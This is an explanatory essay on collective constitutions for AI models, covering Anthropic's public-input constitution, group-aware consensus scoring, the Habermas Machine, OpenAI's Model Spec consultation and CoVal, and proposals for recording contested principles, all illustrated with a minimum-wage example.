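If a company publishes a policy that M should win, its own staff still make the choice. A developer could instead ask members of the public to write the rules. The result is a collective constitution, a list of principles for a model based on the public's votes or deliberation. Participants vote on rules, such as whether a chatbot should present all sides, rather than comparing L with M. A language model then uses the winning rules to judge answers. Because nobody votes on the answers afterwards, people have to settle their disagreements when they choose the principles.

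### How a model judges by written principles

Training a chatbot on a constitution written from public input relies on Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model, instead of a human rater, reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Its choices become the preference pairs that train the reward model, and the last stage of training is the same as with human raters. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) also describes an earlier stage, in which the chatbot learns from answers revised to fit the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the method with the way judges apply general rules to new cases.

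A developer who changes a principle doesn't have to instruct raters again or collect thousands of new votes. Caputo adds that the public can read and debate a list of principles far more easily than a mass of unexplained choices by raters.

The method also hides disagreement. If the 100 raters in the minimum-wage pool had to pick the fairer answer, the two camps might understand "fairer" differently and split 60 to 40. A single judge model would apply one reading every time, so the preference data would look unanimous even though people had not agreed on what fairness requires. Caputo suggests that a model may be more consistent than people, but may also miss some of the meanings that different people would bring to a principle.

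### Collecting rules from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, to train a model on principles from the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues believe it was the first language model trained this way (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

"Collective Constitutional AI" recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by party. It accepted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this screen attracted too many spam answers.

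Participants used Polis, an open-source website for collecting opinions from large groups, to vote on statements. Polis shows one statement at a time, and each person can agree, disagree or pass. Participants could add their own statements for others to vote on after they had voted 30 times or had voted on every statement available. The organizers wrote the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

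Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements, and anything irrelevant or too unclear to understand. They also dropped requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events. That left 275 statements.

Polis next placed each participant on a two-dimensional map of opinion, then used a standard clustering method to group those who voted alike. It found two groups. Huang and colleagues report 708 people in one and 386 in the other, but this is 92 more than took part, so the sizes are only approximate. The researchers chose not to analyse votes by demographic traits, for privacy and ethical reasons, so it isn't clear whether the groups resemble the two parties.

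### Agreement across groups

The organizers ranked statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the approval rates of the groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Here P(agree | group A, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group A agrees with statement s. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does.

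GAC is stricter than majority rule. If 95 percent of the larger group and 30 percent of the smaller one support a statement, it has about 72 percent support overall but a GAC of only 0.29. If each camp in the minimum-wage pool is treated as a group, a rule that the chatbot should argue for the raise would have 60 percent support but a GAC of 0. A rule that it should present both cases would have a GAC of 0.81 if 90 percent of each camp agreed.

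The organizers kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cutoff at a GAC of 0.723. A statement could reach that score with about 85 percent approval in both groups, or with 72 percent in one if the other was unanimous. About 28 percent of the smaller group, or about a tenth of all participants, could therefore block a statement that everyone else supported.

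The organizers chose the cutoff to make the public constitution comparable to Anthropic's standard one, which contained 95 ideas and which the company used for its Claude models. They didn't base it on a theory of how much agreement is enough. If the standard constitution had been longer, the public one would have included more divisive statements.

Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that...". The finished constitution has 75 principles. About half of its concepts overlap with the standard constitution, but it puts more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

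Several rules for handling disagreement were therefore at work:

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Recruiting participants | Match the population on four traits, not including party |
| Writing the first statements and moderating | The organizers decide |
| Voting | Each person approves or rejects a statement, with no measure of how strongly they feel |
| Scoring agreement | Both groups count equally, whatever their size |
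| Keeping 95 ideas | Discard whatever ranks below the cutoff |
| Merging and rewording | The organizers decide, and repeated ideas count once |
| Training | A language model interprets the principles |

### The statements left out

More than half of the 275 statements fell below the cutoff. Two of them were close to opposites. One said the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other said it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups. A statement against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion failed instead because too few people agreed with it overall.

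The organizers had labelled eight of their 21 opening statements potentially controversial. Only the one about conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the final constitution, while the statements on free speech, marginalized communities, historical injustice and support for democracy do not.

Leaving divisive statements out of a constitution doesn't make the model neutral, just as discarding preference pairs doesn't. The choice between the common good and individual liberty is close to what divides people over the minimum wage. If the constitution has no principle on that choice, the judge model relies on whatever it learned elsewhere.

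However, there is a good reason to leave such statements out. If the constitution included both opposing principles, the judge might prefer L when it applied one and R when it applied the other. The reward model would then learn from contradictory judgments, with no rule for resolving them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

### Applying two principles to the minimum wage

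Under the twenty-third principle, the judge should prefer the answer with balanced and objective information "that reflects all sides of a situation". This favours M over both L and R, but it doesn't help the judge choose between L and R, since each covers only one side.

The ninth principle favours the answer that "most contributes to the good of humans". Someone who thinks a higher minimum wage lifts people out of poverty could pick L, and someone who thinks it destroys jobs could pick R. Nearly everyone can support this principle because it leaves out the question they disagree on. The judge model has to supply the missing view about wages, and many current chatbots lean left.

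In Anthropic's original method, the judge applies a randomly chosen principle to each comparison. At least five of the 75 principles clearly favour M, including those on impartiality, on facts over opinion and on acknowledging more than one correct answer. Even if the judge always picks M under those five, L still wins most comparisons if the judge picks it more than about 54 percent of the time under the other 70. A slight lean in how the judge reads vague principles could therefore outweigh several principles that explicitly call for balance.

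Merging the statements made this problem worse. Participants had asked for balanced information on "both sides of the political spectrum" and for all sides of a "political disagreement". The organizers combined these requests with a more general statement, and the result doesn't mention politics. The minimum-wage example would have been settled directly by a principle that answers to neutral questions about disputed policies should give both the case for and the case against.

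The public's principles also applied to only part of the training. Both models that Huang and colleagues compared learned helpfulness from the same human preference data, and learned harmlessness from judgments based on their constitutions. The answer to a polite question about wages may therefore depend more on the preferences of the raters who supplied the helpfulness data than on the constitution.

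### How the publicly guided model behaved

To isolate the effect of the constitution, Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on the standard one, keeping the data and other settings the same. They also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the time. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The last two rows are Elo scores, calculated from the choices of people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply. Claude Instant's score is set at zero.

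| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Harmlessness | 0 | 22 | 0 |

The public's principles barely reduced the model's ability. The 22-point difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant, and it means that people would prefer the standard model in about 53 percent of comparisons.

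The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the text doesn't give enough information to answer a question. The improvement was comparatively large on disability. The principles on equality and disability could explain the improvement, but it could also come partly from a greater readiness to decline to answer, which would lower the model's bias scores even if its underlying bias hadn't changed.

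Huang and colleagues compared the models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of Americans ranging from very conservative to very liberal. The public model matched every group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the standard model did, with similar drops for conservatives and liberals. The researchers think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. Its principles seem to have made it more reserved without moving it left or right, although a model can't offer an answer like M in a poll.

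The public model answered some factual questions more directly than the standard model. Asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why the evidence shows it was real, while the standard model replied that it had no view. On climate change, the public model first disclaimed any judgment, then reported an overwhelming scientific consensus that the change is real and human-caused. The standard model declined to judge. These are only two examples, but they suggest that requiring impartiality needn't produce false balance if the constitution also tells the model to follow the facts.

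Anthropic didn't immediately use the public constitution in its product. Caputo cites an October 2023 news report that Claude still used the constitution the company had written.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis collects statements that people already agree on. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, a system that tries to write new ones. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that norms are legitimate if everyone affected could accept them in free discussion.

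People in small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted possible group statements, a second model predicted how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. Participants then criticized the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views moved closer together.

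The design resembles a jury of personal reward models, except that the real participants respond to the result. On the minimum wage, it might produce a compromise that neither camp had proposed, such as a smaller or slower raise. But that would be a compromise on policy, not a rule for a chatbot, and a model trained to recommend it would be taking a stance, whereas M only explains the dispute.

### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

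OpenAI's Model Spec is a long document that describes how the company's models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices.

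The researchers then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with participants' about 80 percent of the time on average. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An average of 80 percent can hide a partisan split. If everyone agreed with the Model Spec on half of the prompts and people split 60 to 40 in its favor on the rest, the average would still be 80 percent. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, it may have partly predicted what people like instead of applying the document.

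To turn the results into proposals, a researcher read participants' explanations and suggested changes, while a separate automated process searched for rewordings that would bring the rankings closer together. Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and practical limits. The company focused on preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It didn't ask participants to approve the final wording.

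OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the post, describes the changes. OpenAI adopted a clarification that models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but the company declined because of the risk of large-scale targeting. It postponed another popular proposal, to allow erotica for consenting adults, until it had better safeguards.

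The October edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes the new political wording and keeps both restrictions. It allows a user to ask for a persuasive speech in favour of a candidate. But if a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about his vote, the model should offer general arguments and relevant information without tailoring the persuasion to him.

For the minimum wage, the adopted change lets any user request L or R. It doesn't determine which answer someone gets after asking a neutral question, so it doesn't solve the developer's original problem. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which the company is still investing.

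### Rules for one prompt at a time

People can agree on a broad principle and disagree about what it requires. In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset with more specific criteria, which participants in the 2025 exercise had rated and written for individual prompts. A rating of +10 means that an answer should definitely meet the criterion, and −10 means that it definitely should not. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

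One prompt, much like the minimum wage question, asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants wanted evidence from real trials, arguments on both sides, and serious discussion of whether the payments would discourage work. On average, they opposed a clear, one-sided stance. These criteria would select an answer like M and also specify what a good version of it should contain.

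The full dataset keeps criteria that conflict. To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues add up the criteria it meets, each weighted by

mean rating × n^(1/4)

where n is the number of people who rated it. They then divide the total by the highest achievable score. Unlike a vote, a rating shows how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 raters in the minimum-wage pool give +10 to arguing for the raise and the other 40 give it −10. The mean is +2, so L still earns some credit. If all 100 give +6 to setting out both cases, that criterion counts three times as much and M wins.

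A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict. This again discards disagreement, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that the result often reflects the dominant views in their sample. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four criteria is that the response should have a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions. Another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people hold that view, but some religious parents reject it, so a response that affirms it is not neutral.

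In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores matched the combined order on about three quarters of pairs. The criteria therefore predict a crowd's preferences better than one person's. Writing criteria for every prompt is impractical, so a developer would still need general principles for new questions.

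### Recording disagreement in the constitution

Beltoft and colleagues propose keeping divisive principles and labelling them. Writing in November 2026 with a Danish national model in mind, they suggest that each provision should have one of three labels:

- Settled, if deliberation ends without serious objection.
- Contested, if people still disagree. The constitution then gives a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who supports each and why.
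- Underdetermined, if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because the law differs between countries.

A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, divides recognizable groups and not just individuals, and concerns values that evidence can't settle. The last condition would exclude disagreement about the cause of global warming. The same body drafts both versions of a contested provision, so the majority can't weaken the minority's position by writing it badly.

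Under this system, the statements about common good and individual liberty could both stay in the constitution. Reviewers could later check whether the same group kept losing, which they can't do if the constitution includes only the winning statements.

But a contested label shows only that the developer needs a further rule for which answer the reward model should prefer. Beltoft and colleagues leave that rule to developers, who could have the model present the range of views, use the main version by default or defer to a person. For the minimum wage, presenting the range of views selects M, while using the main version could select L if L's supporters had written it.

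### Majorities, samples and moderators

Group-aware consensus let a tenth of participants block a principle, so the criticism that a public constitution is majority rule doesn't fit it. A more accurate criticism is that the veto favours the model's existing behaviour. If neither camp can pass a rule on weighing the common good against individual liberty, the judge model's existing lean decides. Majority rule is a bigger concern with average ratings, because a group large enough to dominate the average can write its own values into the criteria.

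Small samples are a more practical problem. Anthropic's exercise had 1,002 participants, but each voted on only some of the statements. The 275 statements that passed moderation received at most about 139 votes each on average, with about 49 from the smaller group. If the true approval rate is 85 percent in both groups, chance alone can move a statement's GAC by about 0.1 in either direction. The median score was 0.70 and the cutoff was 0.723, so chance probably determined whether many statements made the cutoff.

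A larger sample would fix this at moderate cost. The problem also matters less where several principles express the same idea, as they do for impartiality. OpenAI's exercise has a harder problem, because an average of about 17 people from many countries rated the criteria for each prompt. If a third were American, only five or six Americans rated each prompt's criteria, too few to show how Americans divide on any one question.

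The organizers' power is harder to reduce. They chose the opening statements, removed or merged most submissions, set the cutoff and rewrote the winning statements. Somebody has to do this work, since pilots without opening statements produced confused and irrelevant suggestions. Huang and colleagues had two or three people merge submissions independently, and published the anonymized votes and their calculations so outsiders can test other cutoffs. A developer could also ask participants from each opinion group to approve the final text. Here, that would have let them object to the removal of the references to politics.

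### Whether the public's decision should bind

Participants in Anthropic's exercise read that the company would use their rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". Anthropic trained a model on the rules but did not commit to using them in Claude. OpenAI likewise kept the final decision. Beltoft and colleagues use the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein's distinction between consulting citizens and giving them power. They accept that consultation can be useful, but want organizers to state which they are offering.

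OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political persuasion shows why a developer might want a veto. Participants ranked answers to each prompt in isolation, and nobody asked them to consider what would happen if campaigns sent millions of personalized messages. A company that must follow such votes could adopt a rule its participants would reject after more thought. More deliberation before the vote would address this without giving the company the final decision. If the company keeps its veto, it should at least publish each proposal it rejects and explain why.

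*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) argues that voluntary exercises can't give AI systems legitimate authority. A company that writes its own constitution asks everyone else to trust its political choices. Abiri proposes that citizens draft a constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and that the law require, or at least strongly encourage, training every leading model in the country on it. Abiri also proposes AI courts, which would matter for a principle as vague as contributing to the good of humans.

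On this view, a constitution gets its authority from a political community that can argue about it and revise it, and a one-off survey of 1,000 people has no such community behind it. The permanent minority in the minimum-wage pool would gain a public process in which to campaign for a different rule, which it doesn't have under ordinary training. Abiri concedes that readable principles don't explain individual answers. A user could know that the constitution requires balance and still be unable to find out why the chatbot argued for the raise.

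Making one constitution binding on every leading chatbot would also give each party a stronger reason to flood the consultation or fill the drafting body with its supporters. Users who disliked the result couldn't switch to a model with different rules. Beltoft and colleagues tested part of this danger with simulated agents. Their constitution stayed stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as those acting in good faith held 75 percent of the seats on the deciding committee. That share would be hard to guarantee if the parties chose the committee's members.
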